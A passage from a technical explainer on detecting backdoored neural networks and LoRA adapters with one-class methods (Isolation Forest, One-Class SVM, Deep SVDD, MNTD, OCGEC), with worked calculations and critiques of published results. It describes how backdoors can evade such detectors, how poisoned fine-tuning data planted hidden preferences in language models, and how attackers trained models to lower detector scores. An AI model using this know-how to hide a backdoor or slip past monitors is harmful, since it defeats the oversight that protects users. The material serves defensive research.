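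The firm should calculate the averages and standard deviations from its 60 fitting adapters and apply them unchanged to the calibration adapters and the candidates. In the earlier example, the feature averages 10 in clean adapters with a standard deviation of 2, so a backdoored adapter at 18 has a scaled value of 4. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted their scaling to a mixture of about four benign adapters to each poisoned one, which does no harm in a two-class detector. If the firm did the same with backdoored adapters centred on 18, the average would rise to 11.6 and the standard deviation to about 3.8. The adapter's scaled value would then be 1.7, which looks unremarkable.

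Some builders also reduce the number of features, especially when there are too many for the number of clean models. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the combinations of features that vary most and drops the rest. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) used random projection, which mixes the weights in fixed random proportions, to describe every layer by 2,000 numbers. It then applied PCA across each network's layers, kept 90% of the variation, and extracted the features for a two-class classifier. The classifier reached an AUC of 91% on digit classifiers and 89% on object detectors. Keeping more or fewer components made the results worse, as did skipping PCA, but a one-class builder can't tune the number this way without compromised models to test on.

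PCA can also drop the one combination that would reveal a backdoor, because it ranks combinations by how much they vary, not by how well they separate clean models from backdoored ones. Zhong and Raghunathan show a similar failure within a single backdoored language model, where they applied PCA to its activations on 626 ordinary prompts and some that contained the trigger. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the ordinary ones when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were only 10. A direction taken from the model's weight changes separated the two groups cleanly, although it ranked only twelfth by singular value in its matrix, so a feature that recorded only the largest singular value could have missed it too.

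The problem is worse for a one-class detector, because PCA is fitted only to clean models, with no triggered or backdoored examples. Suppose the firm uses two scaled features, the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, with a correlation of 0.95, since they usually rise and fall together. PCA turns them into a sum and a difference. The sum accounts for 97.5% of the variation among clean adapters, so a firm that keeps only enough components to explain 90% of the variation will drop the difference.

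Suppose a backdoored adapter has a largest singular value one standard deviation above average and a norm one standard deviation below, which means that its change is unusually concentrated. The two deviations cancel in the sum, so the adapter looks exactly average after PCA. Their difference, which PCA drops, is more than six standard deviations from the clean average. The firm can guard against this by recording the size of what PCA drops as an extra feature. That size is about 1.4 for this adapter and typically around 0.2 for clean ones.

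## Scoring a candidate with an Isolation Forest

The firm now needs a rule that turns an adapter's 20 features into one anomaly score. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) proposed a popular one, the Isolation Forest. It cuts the data at random places and counts the cuts needed to separate a point from the rest. A point far from the others usually takes only a few cuts to separate, while a point surrounded by others takes many. In an illustration from the 2008 paper, reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Bucharest, an ordinary point took 12 cuts and an outlier took 4.

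### Building the trees

The program builds each tree in the forest from the clean reference models:

1. Draw a random subsample of ψ reference models.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Pick a random cut between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the group. Models below the cut go left and the others go right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each new group until every model is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit. The limit is log₂ ψ, rounded up, which is 6 for 60 models.

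To score a candidate, the program sends it down every tree and counts the cuts it meets in each, which is the path length, h(x). If the candidate reaches the depth limit in a group that still holds several references, the program adds an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them. *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests* (2021) explains that stopping early does little harm because only points with below-average depths can count as outliers.

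Suppose the first cut in one tree is on the energy share, and the candidate lands on the high side with 4 of the 60 references. The next cut, on a kurtosis, leaves it with one reference, so its path length is 2. In another tree, the candidate is still grouped with 5 references after six cuts. The program adds 2.57 for a group of 5, which gives a path length of 8.57.

Each cut falls within one feature's own range, so the features' units don't matter and the firm can skip the scaling that a distance-based detector would need.

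### From path length to score

The anomaly score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(ψ)), with c(ψ) = 2H(ψ−1) − 2(ψ−1)/ψ.

E[h(x)] is the candidate's average path length over all the trees, and H(n) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. c(ψ) is the average path length of ψ points in a tree where every gap between neighbouring points is equally likely to be cut. The function c also gives the estimate for unfinished groups, which is c(5) = 2.57 for a group of five points.

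For ψ = 60, H(59) is about 4.663, so c(60) = 9.326 − 1.967 = 7.36. A candidate with an average path of 4 scores 2^(−4/7.36), or about 0.69. Other path lengths give these scores:

| Average path length | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.57 |
| 7.36 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.43 |

The score depends on the subsample size ψ as well as the average path length. When ψ is 256, the normalizing constant c is 10.25, and an average path length of 4 gives a score of 0.76. A firm that enlarges its pool therefore has to set its threshold again.

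### The settings

Most software builds 100 trees by default. A single tree is unreliable because, as *An Introduction to Isolation Forests* points out, the depth it gives a point varies a lot by chance. If a candidate's path length has a standard deviation of 2 cuts from tree to tree, the average over 100 trees is uncertain by about 0.2 cuts, or 0.01 in the score. With 1,000 trees, the uncertainty in the score falls to about 0.003. The firm can easily run that many, since scoring 1,000 candidates with 1,000 trees takes at most 6 million comparisons between two numbers.

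The random seed determines which subsamples, features and cuts the program draws. *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024), a study of astronomical data, ran a forest of 100 trees, each built from 256 objects, with three different seeds. The 100 highest-scoring objects included 11 artefacts (false detections) in one run, 48 in another and 22 in the third. Some of this variation presumably came from which 256 objects each tree drew. That can't happen when every tree contains all 60 adapters, but the features and cuts still vary, so the firm should average the scores from several seeds. Picking the seed that caught the most known backdoors would mean using the test models to fit the detector.

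The usual subsample of 256 models per tree is larger than most pools of clean models. Only two of the studies compared earlier have more reference models than that, with 2,048 each. When there are fewer than 256, *IsolationForest* in the Python library scikit-learn puts every model into every tree, so the trees differ only in their random cuts.

A smaller subsample can help if some of the references are bad. Liu and colleagues' longer paper, *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, says subsampling reduces "masking", in which anomalies are so numerous that they hide one another. In the earlier pool of 60 adapters, 3 share a backdoor. If every tree contains all 60, the three bad references can make a candidate with the same backdoor look less isolated in every tree. If each tree draws only 15 adapters, about 41% of the trees contain none of the three. But these smaller trees stop after 4 cuts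 and describe the clean adapters more crudely. MathWorks, whose software also defaults to 256 or the whole pool, advises users to experiment with the size. Someone building a one-class detector can only do that by checking how stable the clean scores are.

The "contamination" setting only moves the cutoff for labeling a model an outlier. It doesn't make the forest robust to bad references. In scikit-learn, a contamination of 0.05 labels about 5% of the fitting models as outliers, which would be 3 of the firm's 60 clean adapters. The default setting flags any score above 0.5. Neither choice changes the scores, and the firm can ignore both if it sets its own threshold from the calibration adapters. However, scikit-learn reports the negative of the score defined above, so lower numbers there mean more unusual models.

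### A signal in one feature out of 20

Each cut uses one of the 20 features, chosen with equal probability. A path has at most 6 cuts, so it uses a given feature at most 6/20 = 0.3 times on average. The chance that a six-cut path never uses that feature is (19/20)⁶, or 74%.

Suppose a backdoor changes only the energy share of the output projection. Suppose also, generously, that every tree that uses this feature gives the adapter a path of 4, while the others give it the average path of 7.36. Its average path is then

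0.26 × 4 + 0.74 × 7.36 = 6.5,

and its score is 0.54. An adapter with a path of 4 in every tree would score 0.69.

Adding trees makes the backdoored adapter's score of 0.54 more precise but doesn't raise it. That score stands out if nearly all clean adapters score below 0.50, but not if one in ten scores above 0.54. This may be why Liu and colleagues reported good results on data with many irrelevant features. Those features weaken the signal, but a strong signal can still be detectable if the clean scores are close together.

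A backdoor that shifts several features is much easier to catch. If it shifts 5 of the 20, a six-cut path cuts on those features 1.5 times on average, and only 18% of such paths miss them all. A backdoored LoRA adapter could plausibly shift several features at once because many of them, such as the energy share and the entropy, are related.

Lelle chose 19 features to test whether a backdoor concentrates an adapter's change in a few directions, makes the change larger, or affects the adapter's two thin matrices differently. A forest would have made many of its cuts on features less useful than the norms, and a builder with only clean adapters would have had no grounds for dropping those features.

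The forest is even weaker when the signal is in a combination of features. In the earlier PCA example, neither the backdoored adapter's largest singular value nor its norm was unusual alone, so a tree has to cut on both to expose the unusual combination. Only about 6% of paths with six cuts do.

### Candidates outside the clean range

Every cut falls between the lowest and highest reference in its group, leaving at least one reference on each side. A candidate therefore never ends up alone, however strange it is.

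In the earlier example, a feature averages 10 in clean adapters, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 60 clean values will typically be around 14.6. Adapters at 15, 18 and 100 all fall on the same side of every cut on this feature as that highest value, so they get the same score if their other 19 features are the same. A simple limit at three standard deviations above the mean, or 16, would flag the adapters at 18 and 100 but not the one at 15.

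An example in the scikit-learn documentation shows why this matters for a one-class detector. It fits a forest to the values −1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 100, and the forest flags a new value of 90. The forest can do this because the fitting data already include an extreme value, 100, so the first cut nearly always falls in the wide gap below it.

If the forest is fit only to clean data, the 100 is left out. The new value of 90 then follows the same path as 0.5, the highest remaining value. The first cut falls between −1.1 and 0.3 seven times out of eight, and separating 0.5 from 0.3 then takes a second cut. The average path is 1.875 and c(3) is 1.67, which gives 90 a score of 0.46. The clean value of −1.1 scores 0.63, so the forest rates it as more unusual than 90.

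Lelle's best feature on the smaller Qwen model would cause the same problem. Its value was higher in every backdoored adapter than in any clean one, so at each cut on that feature, a forest fitted to the clean adapters would send every backdoored adapter down the same branch as the clean adapter with the highest value.

Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that the method is effective at finding isolated points within a finite sample. That result applies to a forest fitted to data that include the anomalies, but not directly to a candidate that the builder kept out of the fitting data. Liu and colleagues report that the method also works well when the fitting data contain no anomalies. This is possible because a candidate beyond the edge of the clean range follows the same short paths as the outermost references. If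 few clean models are near that edge, the candidate gets a high score, but the score doesn't measure how far beyond the edge it is.

The firm could avoid this problem by adding each candidate to the 60 references and fitting a new forest before scoring it. The feature's range would then include the candidate's value. The first cut on the feature above would isolate an adapter at 18 about 27% of the time and one at 100 about 90% of the time. The firm would have to fit 1,000 small forests, which still takes little compute, and score its calibration adapters the same way. It shouldn't add all 1,000 candidates at once, because the forest would then be fitted mostly to unvetted adapters, and a backdoor that many of them shared would look normal.

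### Extended and deep variants

Cutting on one feature at a time also distorts the scores of points inside the range. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) shows this with two-feature data. When the data form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), a point near (4, 0) meets many more cuts than one near (3, 3) and so looks more normal, although both are well outside the cloud. When the data form two clouds, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the forest also gives low scores near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there are no data. Hariri and colleagues call these "ghost" clusters. A pool of adapters with two distinct groups could produce them too, and a backdoored adapter that combined one feature value from each group might go unnoticed.

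Their extended version makes each cut at a random slope, so that it depends on a weighted mixture of features. They fitted both versions to 2,000 points and then scored those points along with 200 added anomalies. The AUCs were:

| Data | Standard forest | Extended forest |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud | 91.9% | 99.9% |
| Two clouds | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| Wavy line | 80.9% | 92.4% |

Hariri and colleagues designed these datasets to expose the flaw, so the gains are probably larger than a typical user would see.

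The extended forest helps less with the firm's other difficulties. If all 20 scaled features count in every cut, a backdoor that shifts one of them by 4 standard deviations typically moves the adapter by only 4/√20, or about 0.9 standard deviations, in the direction that the cut measures. The signal is therefore present in every cut but weak in most. Scores still level off far from the data, as in the standard forest, and the firm would have to scale its features again.

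Another change keeps the trees but bases the score on something other than path length. *Isolation forests* (2021) tested scores based on how densely the reference points fill a candidate's final region. With extended forests on six benchmark datasets, one such score raised the AUC from 76% to 85% on one dataset and from 61% to 70% on another, and changed it by at most about one percentage point on the other four.

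Deep Isolation Forest, a 2023 variant, first passes the features through neural networks with random weights. It then makes straight cuts on the networks' outputs, which amount to curved cuts on the original features and can reveal combinations that straight cuts on those features miss. But the networks are untrained, so they give informative features no more weight than useless ones. Most isolation-based methods share this limit because they usually involve no learning, according to the survey *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024).

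### Tests on models, updates and data

There appears to be no published test of an Isolation Forest fitted to clean models and used to find compromised ones, so its detection rate for that task is unknown. *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* reports a higher AUC for the Isolation Forest than for a One-Class SVM, but on other kinds of data. Unnervik and Marcel tested a one-class detector on backdoored networks, but they fitted a statistical distribution to the weights instead of using an Isolation Forest.

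The closest uses come from federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared model by sending in updates. In *FIDELIS* (2025), each client builds its own Isolation Forest to judge whether updates are poisoned. The client trains a model on a public dataset and, for each batch of data, records nine statistics of the gradients, the adjustments that training makes. It summarizes each statistic with five numbers, giving 45 features, and repeats the process to simulate other clients until it has enough examples. This resembles a one-class detector with shadow models, but it judges updates during training, when the client knows the starting model and the training procedure.

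*Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022) fits a forest to the losses, or training errors, that all clients, honest and malicious, report while jointly training an image generator. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Because the forest is fitted to malicious clients as well as honest ones, it can isolate a malicious client directly, without the range problem described above. It isn't a one-class detector, however, because it has no trusted reference set.

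Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used an Isolation Forest on training data in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a language model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that openly showed the preference and fine-tuned other models on the rest, but those models still picked up the preference. As one of 11 defences, they converted each question and answer into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and filtered the examples by running an Isolation Forest on the vectors. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining examples and asked it 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". The table shows how often it named the target, compared with a control in which they removed 10% of the data at random.

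| Target | After random removal | After the Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 50% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% |
| Stalin | 59% | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% |

On average, the model named the target 57% of the time after filtering with the forest and 60% after random removal, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 questions per target. The result is only weak evidence about screening models, and the test was hard even for screening data, because every example in these datasets came from the poisoned source. If Draganov and colleagues fitted the forest to the suspect data, as is usual with such filters, it had no clean majority to isolate the poison from. They don't give the forest's settings. Because none of the 11 data-level defences reliably stopped the attack, they recommend that developers also audit the finished model.

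## Scoring a candidate with a One-Class SVM and its neural versions

A One-Class SVM (support vector machine) draws a boundary around the clean reference models and scores a candidate by its position relative to that boundary. Its neural versions use a trained network for part of the calculation. Two research teams have tested neural versions on backdoored models, so we have detection results for them, unlike for the Isolation Forest.

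*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) aims to find a simple region that contains most of the data. The probability that a new point from the same source falls outside this region should be at most a chosen value, ν (nu).

### The optimisation problem

The method treats each feature vector x as a point φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions. In that space, it looks for a flat surface with nearly all the clean models on one side and the origin on the other. For n reference models, the problem is to

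minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/νn) Σξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every model i.

- *w* sets the direction of the surface, and w·φ(x) measures how far a model lies in that direction.
- *ρ* is the level a model must reach to count as normal. The surface is ρ/‖w‖ away from the origin, so making ‖w‖ small and ρ large pushes it up against the clean models.
- *ξᵢ* is the amount by which model i falls short of ρ. It is zero for models on the normal side.
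- *1/(νn)* is the price of each unit of shortfall. A small ν makes the price high, so few clean models end up outside.

Nobody has to calculate φ(x) itself, because the solution needs only the products φ(x)·φ(y), and a function called a kernel supplies those. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²),

which measures how similar two models are. It is 1 for identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width s sets how quickly it falls.

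Solving the problem with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for constraints like these, gives each reference model a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1, none is negative and none exceeds 1/(νn). With higher scores meaning more unusual, as elsewhere, the anomaly score is

score(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

A candidate with a score above zero lies outside the boundary. Only the reference models with a weight above zero, called support vectors, affect the score.

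The three clean values that caused trouble for the Isolation Forest, −1.1, 0.3 and 0.5, show how this works. With a width of 1 and ν = 1/3, the solution gives a weight of ½ to each of the outer values and none to 0.3. The level ρ is then 0.64, and the scores are:

| Value | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (clean) | −0.04 |
| −1.1 and 0.5 (clean) | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 90 | 0.64 |

The forest gave 90 a lower anomaly score than the clean value −1.1. The One-Class SVM ranks the two correctly, because a value far from every reference has almost no similarity to any of them. But its scores also level off, so a value of 90 scores barely more than a value of 3, and no candidate can score above ρ.

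### What ν guarantees

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in the journal version of the 1999 report, prove that at most a fraction ν of the models used for fitting fall outside the boundary and at least a fraction ν are support vectors. Both limits follow from the weights.

With the firm's 60 fitting adapters and ν = 0.05, νn = 3, so no weight can exceed 1/3. Every adapter outside the boundary has this maximum weight, and the weights add up to 1, so at most 3 adapters can be outside. The 1/3 limit also means that at least 3 adapters must have nonzero weight, so there are at least 3 support vectors.

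The guarantee covers only the 60 adapters used to fit the boundary, not new ones, even though the original aim was a limit on new points. Under mild conditions, both shares converge to ν as the sample grows very large, but 60 adapters is not a very large sample.

In a One-Class SVM, ν limits the share of fitting examples that fall outside the boundary, but the false positive rate on new examples can be higher. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a defence for a language model that looks up policy rules in a database. It fits a One-Class SVM to 60 legitimate rules to detect poisoned ones, and gives as one reason for this choice that ν "directly controls the maximum false positive rate". With ν set to 0.2, as in the paper, the theorem guarantees only that at most 12 of the 60 fitting rules lie outside the boundary. The defence then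 replaces the usual cut-off of zero with one that about 3% of the fitting rules (about two) fail. Both figures describe the rules used for fitting, so the defence could wrongly flag a much higher share of new legitimate rules.

The firm avoids the problem by setting its threshold from the 40 calibration adapters. It still has to choose ν, because ν changes the shape of the boundary. At ν = 1, every adapter has a weight of 1/60, and the score depends only on the candidate's average similarity to the whole pool. At a small ν, a few adapters near the edge have most of the weight. The scikit-learn default of 0.5 allows up to 30 of the 60 clean adapters to fall outside the boundary.

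A small ν also gives some protection against bad references. If 3 of the 60 adapters share a backdoor, ν = 0.05 allows all three to fall outside the boundary. However, three unusual clean adapters might be left out instead, because the backdoored ones resemble one another, which makes each of them look more normal.

### Choosing the width

The width matters more than ν and is harder to choose. If the 20 features are unrelated and the firm has scaled each to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two clean adapters averages about 40.

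A kernel width of 1 is too narrow. The similarity between two typical adapters is then exp(−20), or about 2 in a billion, so each of the 60 adapters used for fitting is similar only to itself. All 60 become support vectors with weights of about 1/60, and ρ is also about 1/60. They all lie on the boundary, which satisfies the guarantee for any ν. But a new clean adapter has almost no similarity to any of them and falls outside, so the false positive rate is close to 100%, even though ν is 0.05 and the method rejects none of the adapters used for fitting.

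When the width is much too large, the boundary becomes a sphere around the clean adapters, whatever shape they form. The detector then accepts the backdoored adapter from the earlier example, whose largest singular value is one standard deviation above average and whose norm is one below, even though the two features have a correlation of 0.95 among clean adapters. On those two features, the clean adapters form a long thin band, and a circle around nearly all of them has a radius of roughly 3. The backdoored adapter is only 1.4 from the centre, so it falls inside the circle.

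If the firm used only those two features, a width of about 0.5 would probably catch that adapter, because the adapter's similarity to the middle of the clean band would be about 0.02. But one width applies to every feature, and 0.5 is even narrower than the width that rejected every new clean adapter when the firm used all 20.

A very wide kernel also weakens a signal in a single feature. Suppose a backdoor shifts one feature 4 standard deviations from its average and leaves the other 19 unchanged. If the features follow bell curves, a sphere that wrongly flags 5% of new clean adapters will catch this adapter about 70% of the time, or about 27% of the time if the shift is 3 standard deviations. A rule that used only that feature would do much better, but the firm doesn't know which feature the backdoor will shift.

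The firm can use clean adapters to detect a width that is far too narrow. One sign is a large number of support vectors. Removing an adapter that isn't a support vector hardly moves the boundary. If the firm left out each of the 60 adapters in turn and tested it with a detector fitted to the other 59, the detectors would reject at most about 12 adapters if only 12 were support vectors, but could reject all 60 if all were support vectors.

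The firm can't tell from clean adapters alone whether a width is too large. Once it sets the threshold to flag 2 of the 40 clean calibration adapters, every reasonable width gives the same false positive rate on them. The widths differ in how many backdoored adapters they catch, which the firm can measure only if it has backdoored adapters to test. Even then, the best width for a backdoor that breaks a correlation may be wrong for one that shifts a single feature.

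Builders therefore tend to set the width by a rule of thumb. One rule uses the median distance between reference models, which is about 6 in this example. Another is scikit-learn's default, which gives about 3.2. Neither rule takes backdoors into account. The firm should pick one before it looks at any test results. It can't copy the width from another study, because the right value depends on the number of features and how the builder scaled them.

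### From planes to spheres to networks

Tax and Duin (1999) proposed a close relative called Support Vector Domain Description, or SVDD. It looks for the smallest sphere that encloses the data. In the same notation as before, with centre c and radius R, it minimises

R² + (1/νn) Σξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods give the same boundary. Every model has a similarity of 1 to itself, so

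‖φ(x) − c‖² = 1 − 2c·φ(x) + ‖c‖².

Only c·φ(x) varies from one model to another, so being close to the centre of the sphere is the same as being far along the direction c. The sphere and the flat surface therefore separate the same models, and a firm that has tried one gains nothing by trying the other.

Deep SVDD, from 2018, keeps the sphere but replaces the fixed φ with a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs for clean models fit inside a small sphere. The one-class neural network, from the same year, does the same for the flat surface. It replaces w·φ(x) with the output of a network g and minimises

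½‖θ‖² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ρ − g(xᵢ)) − ρ,

where θ stands for the network's weights.

Training the network could help when nobody knows which features to use, but it loses the Gaussian kernel's guarantee that a candidate far from every reference gets a high anomaly score. Both training objectives use only clean models, so the network can meet them by treating every model as normal, including models unlike any it has seen. In the extreme case, a Deep SVDD network gives the same output for every input, and the sphere shrinks to a single point where all models lie, clean or compromised.

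### MNTD: what a model answers to ten queries

Xu and colleagues built the first of the two tested detectors, MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which they released in 2019 and published in 2021. It uses only a model's outputs, joining those from 10 queries into one feature vector, which is 100 numbers long for a ten-class model. A small two-layer network turns this vector into a score.

The queries start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the scoring network. This is possible because the defender can trace how changing a query affects a shadow model's output. To score the candidate, the defender needs only its outputs on the finished queries.

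The one-class version uses the one-class neural network's training objective and learns from 2,048 clean shadow models. The two-class version adds 2,048 backdoored shadow models with randomly chosen triggers, target classes and poisoning rates. On handwritten digits, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train, so training the shadow models for the one-class version takes just under seven hours on one graphics card. Scoring a candidate then takes less than three milliseconds.

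Xu and colleagues tested both versions on five tasks. The attacks either put a small pattern on the input or blended a faint pattern over the whole input. In the table, the accuracy gap is the clean target models' accuracy minus the clean shadow models' accuracy, in percentage points. The next column gives the percentage points of accuracy that the target models lost because of the backdoor.

| Task and trigger | Accuracy gap | Cost of backdoor | One-class AUC | Two-class AUC |
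|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pattern | 3.3 | 0.1 | 61.63% | 99.77% |
| Digits, blended | 3.3 | 0.2 | 50% or below | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, pattern | 22.0 | 0.1 | 63.99% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 22.0 | 1.8 | 73.77% | 95.45% |
| Speech, pattern | 17.4 | 0.2 | 87.45% | 99.90% |
| Speech, blended | 17.4 | −0.1 | 85.91% | 99.83% |
| Electricity use, pattern | 16.2 | 1.7 | 94.36% | 98.10% |
| Electricity use, blended | 16.2 | 2.3 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
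| Film reviews, pattern | 2.1 | 0.2 | 50% or below | 89.23% |

(For electricity use, the accuracy figures are themselves AUCs, because one kind of customer is much rarer than the other.)

The two-class version did well on every task, while the one-class version matched it on one task and did no better than chance on two others. Both versions used outputs from the same target models, so a backdoor was detectable from them. The one-class version's failures therefore came from its choice of queries or from how it scored the answers.

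### Why the one-class version failed

Xu and colleagues do not explain the failures. The accuracy gap is an obvious possible cause, since a detector fitted to weak shadow models might classify any strong model as anomalous.

The table doesn't support this as the main cause. The gap is smallest for film reviews and digits, where the one-class version did worst, and over 16 points for electricity use, where it did best. The gap may also have little effect on AUC, because AUC compares backdoored target models with clean ones, and both are more accurate than the shadow models. If the gap raised all the target models' scores equally, the AUC wouldn't change.

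The gap could still make the detector useless in practice. A firm that set its threshold using clean shadow models might flag nearly every candidate, clean or not, and the AUC would not reflect this.

The choice of queries is a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues found that the tuned queries for the digit task contained small local patterns, somewhat like triggers, in the two-class version, but looked more like ordinary digits in the one-class version. They attribute this to the one-class version having to fit the clean models as well as possible. Because a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on ordinary inputs, tuning on clean models alone may have led the one-class version to queries that are least able to expose a backdoor.

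If so, the detector should do best when a backdoor disturbs a model's ordinary behaviour, and the results partly fit. The AUC was between 74% and 99.98% in the three tests where the backdoor reduced accuracy by at least 1.7 points, and 64% or lower in four of the other six. The other two, both speech tests, had AUCs of 86% and 87% despite almost no loss of accuracy, so this can't be the full explanation.

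The one-class version's score also varies with the type of attack. On digits, it scored 97.09% against a backdoor that changes every digit to the next one, and 61.63% against the ordinary pattern attack. Against an attack that edits a finished model's weights, it scored 50% or below on both digits and CIFAR-10, while the two-class version scored about 99% on both without training on that kind of attack. Training on a wide range of simulated backdoors prepared the detector for an unfamiliar one better than training on none, so the usual argument for one-class detectors, that they don't depend on guessing the attack, did not hold here.

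### OCGEC: networks as graphs

Jiang and colleagues built the second detector, OCGEC (One-Class Graph Embedding Classification), which reads the weights instead of querying the model. It works in three stages:

1. *Turn the network into a graph.* In an image classifier, each filter (a small block of weights that the network slides across the picture) becomes a node, described by its own weights. Lines connect every filter to every filter in the next layer.
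2. *Learn to summarise graphs.* A second network, the encoder, trains on the graphs of clean models. The program blanks out 75% of the nodes, and the encoder learns to describe the graph well enough for another network to fill them in.
3. *Fit a sphere.* The program averages the encoder's description of the nodes in each layer and joins the averages into one vector per model. Deep SVDD then adjusts the encoder so that the clean models' vectors fit inside a small sphere. A candidate outside the sphere counts as backdoored.

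Hidden units have no fixed order, and averaging over a layer only partly solves this problem. The average is the same whatever order the layer's units are in, but each filter's weights follow the order of the filters in the previous layer. Reordering that previous layer therefore rearranges the numbers that describe each node in the next one, even though the network's behaviour is unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues tested the detector against the two attacks that Xu and colleagues used, a random mixture of such triggers, and WaNet, an attack originally designed to warp pictures slightly. The AUCs were:

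| Task | Pattern | Blended | Mixture | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 97.27% | 88.19% | 99.09% | 99.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.36% | 85.94% | 98.42% | 100% |
| Speech | 94.53% | 91.41% | 98.23% | 96.50% |
| Film reviews | 93.75% | – | 92.97% | 100% |

These results vary much less than those of one-class MNTD, which ranged from 50% or below to 88.67% in the same comparison. Jiang and colleagues summarise their results as AUCs above 98%, but only six of the 15 are that high, and the average is about 95%.

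They also kept the one-class step and changed how they described the models. Under the pattern attack, the AUCs were:

| Description of the model | CIFAR-10 | Speech | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 50% or below | 50% or below | 50% or below |
| Variational graph auto-encoder | 60.67% | 57.44% | 72.21% |
| DeepWalk (random walks on the graph) | 73.82% | 69.65% | 75.37% |
| Standard masked auto-encoder | 84.36% | 90.16% | 87.92% |
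| OCGEC's own encoder | 93.36% | 94.53% | 93.75% |

The way the model was described determined whether the detector performed at chance or reached an AUC above 90%. The PCA result suggests that a one-class boundary can't make up for poor features. It isn't evidence against using PCA on a LoRA adapter's 20 numbers, which don't have the ordering problem.

The detector may not need all 2,048 of its reference models. Jiang and colleagues report good results with far fewer, and steady improvement as the number grows. For six larger types of network, they used 200 reference models and got AUCs between 86.56% and 94.88%. Each test had only 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, so an AUC near 90% could be off by about nine points either way, and the ranking of the six types means little.

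### How far to trust OCGEC's results

Jiang and colleagues used the test AUC to decide when to stop training. With 128 test models of each kind, this would add only a few points by luck. The concern is greater for Deep SVDD because it can collapse. OCGEC moves the centre of the sphere to the average of the clean models after every round, and nothing in its objective prevents collapse. An encoder with all its weights at zero would give every model the same vector, shrinking the radius to zero and bringing the objective to its lowest possible value. Longer training could make the detector worse while the objective appeared to improve. The test AUC would show when to stop, but a defender with no backdoored models couldn't compute it.

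As noted earlier, the clean test models may have been trained on far less data than the backdoored ones. If so, the traffic-sign test compared clean models that were about 45% accurate with backdoored ones that were about 97% accurate, which could be told apart by accuracy alone, without a graph encoder. Jiang and colleagues also trained some clean models on 50% of the data and report their accuracy (97.37% for traffic signs), but they don't make clear which clean models they used in the test.

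The results suggest that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. All backdoored models for a given task were trained on the same share of the data, yet the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 86% for one attack and 100% for another. Clean and backdoored models were also well separated on film reviews, where models trained on 2% of the data are nearly as accurate as those trained on 50%. A fair test would still need clean and backdoored models trained on equal amounts of data.

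The comparison against other methods also has smaller problems. Jiang and colleagues report AUCs of 73.27% and 78.61% for activation clustering, an older method, on traffic signs. Xu and colleagues reported exactly the same figures for it on handwritten digits. The match is hard to explain by chance, and a copying mistake seems more likely. Jiang and colleagues also state that they applied only the pattern attack to film reviews, but they report results for three attacks. These problems make OCGEC's lead over the other methods less certain than it looks in the tables, though they don't show that OCGEC fails.

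Neither detector is safe from an attacker who has a copy of it. Xu and colleagues found that an attacker could always evade the two-class version of MNTD by training a model to lower its MNTD score, with almost no loss of accuracy or of the backdoor's effect. Choosing the scoring network's weights at random and keeping them secret brought the AUC back to 76% to 97%. Jiang and colleagues report that OCGEC, without such secrecy, reached AUCs of 75% to 97% against two attacks designed to evade it.

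### Later work, and what suits a small pool

Few if any later studies seem to have fitted a One-Class SVM or Deep SVDD to whole models. *DeBUGCN* (2025) also turns a network's weights into a graph, starting with the last layer alone, but it trains a two-class classifier on the graphs. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Lelle used a One-Class SVM or Deep SVDD on LoRA adapters.

The firm's 60 fitting adapters are probably too few for the neural versions, since even the smallest OCGEC experiment used 200 clean models. A plain One-Class SVM on the 20 scaled features is practical. It fits in well under a second and, unlike the Isolation Forest, reliably gives high scores to candidates far outside the clean range. Its main weakness is that the firm has to choose the width largely by convention.

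## Scoring a candidate by density, distance or range

A One-Class SVM requires the firm to choose a kernel width that it can't check. Simpler scores avoid that choice, and most of them make it easier to see why a candidate scored high. A range score checks whether each feature lies within the limits found in clean models. A distance score measures how far the candidate is from those models, and a density score estimates how common similar models are. Researchers have tried all three kinds of score on backdoored models.

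### Limits on each feature

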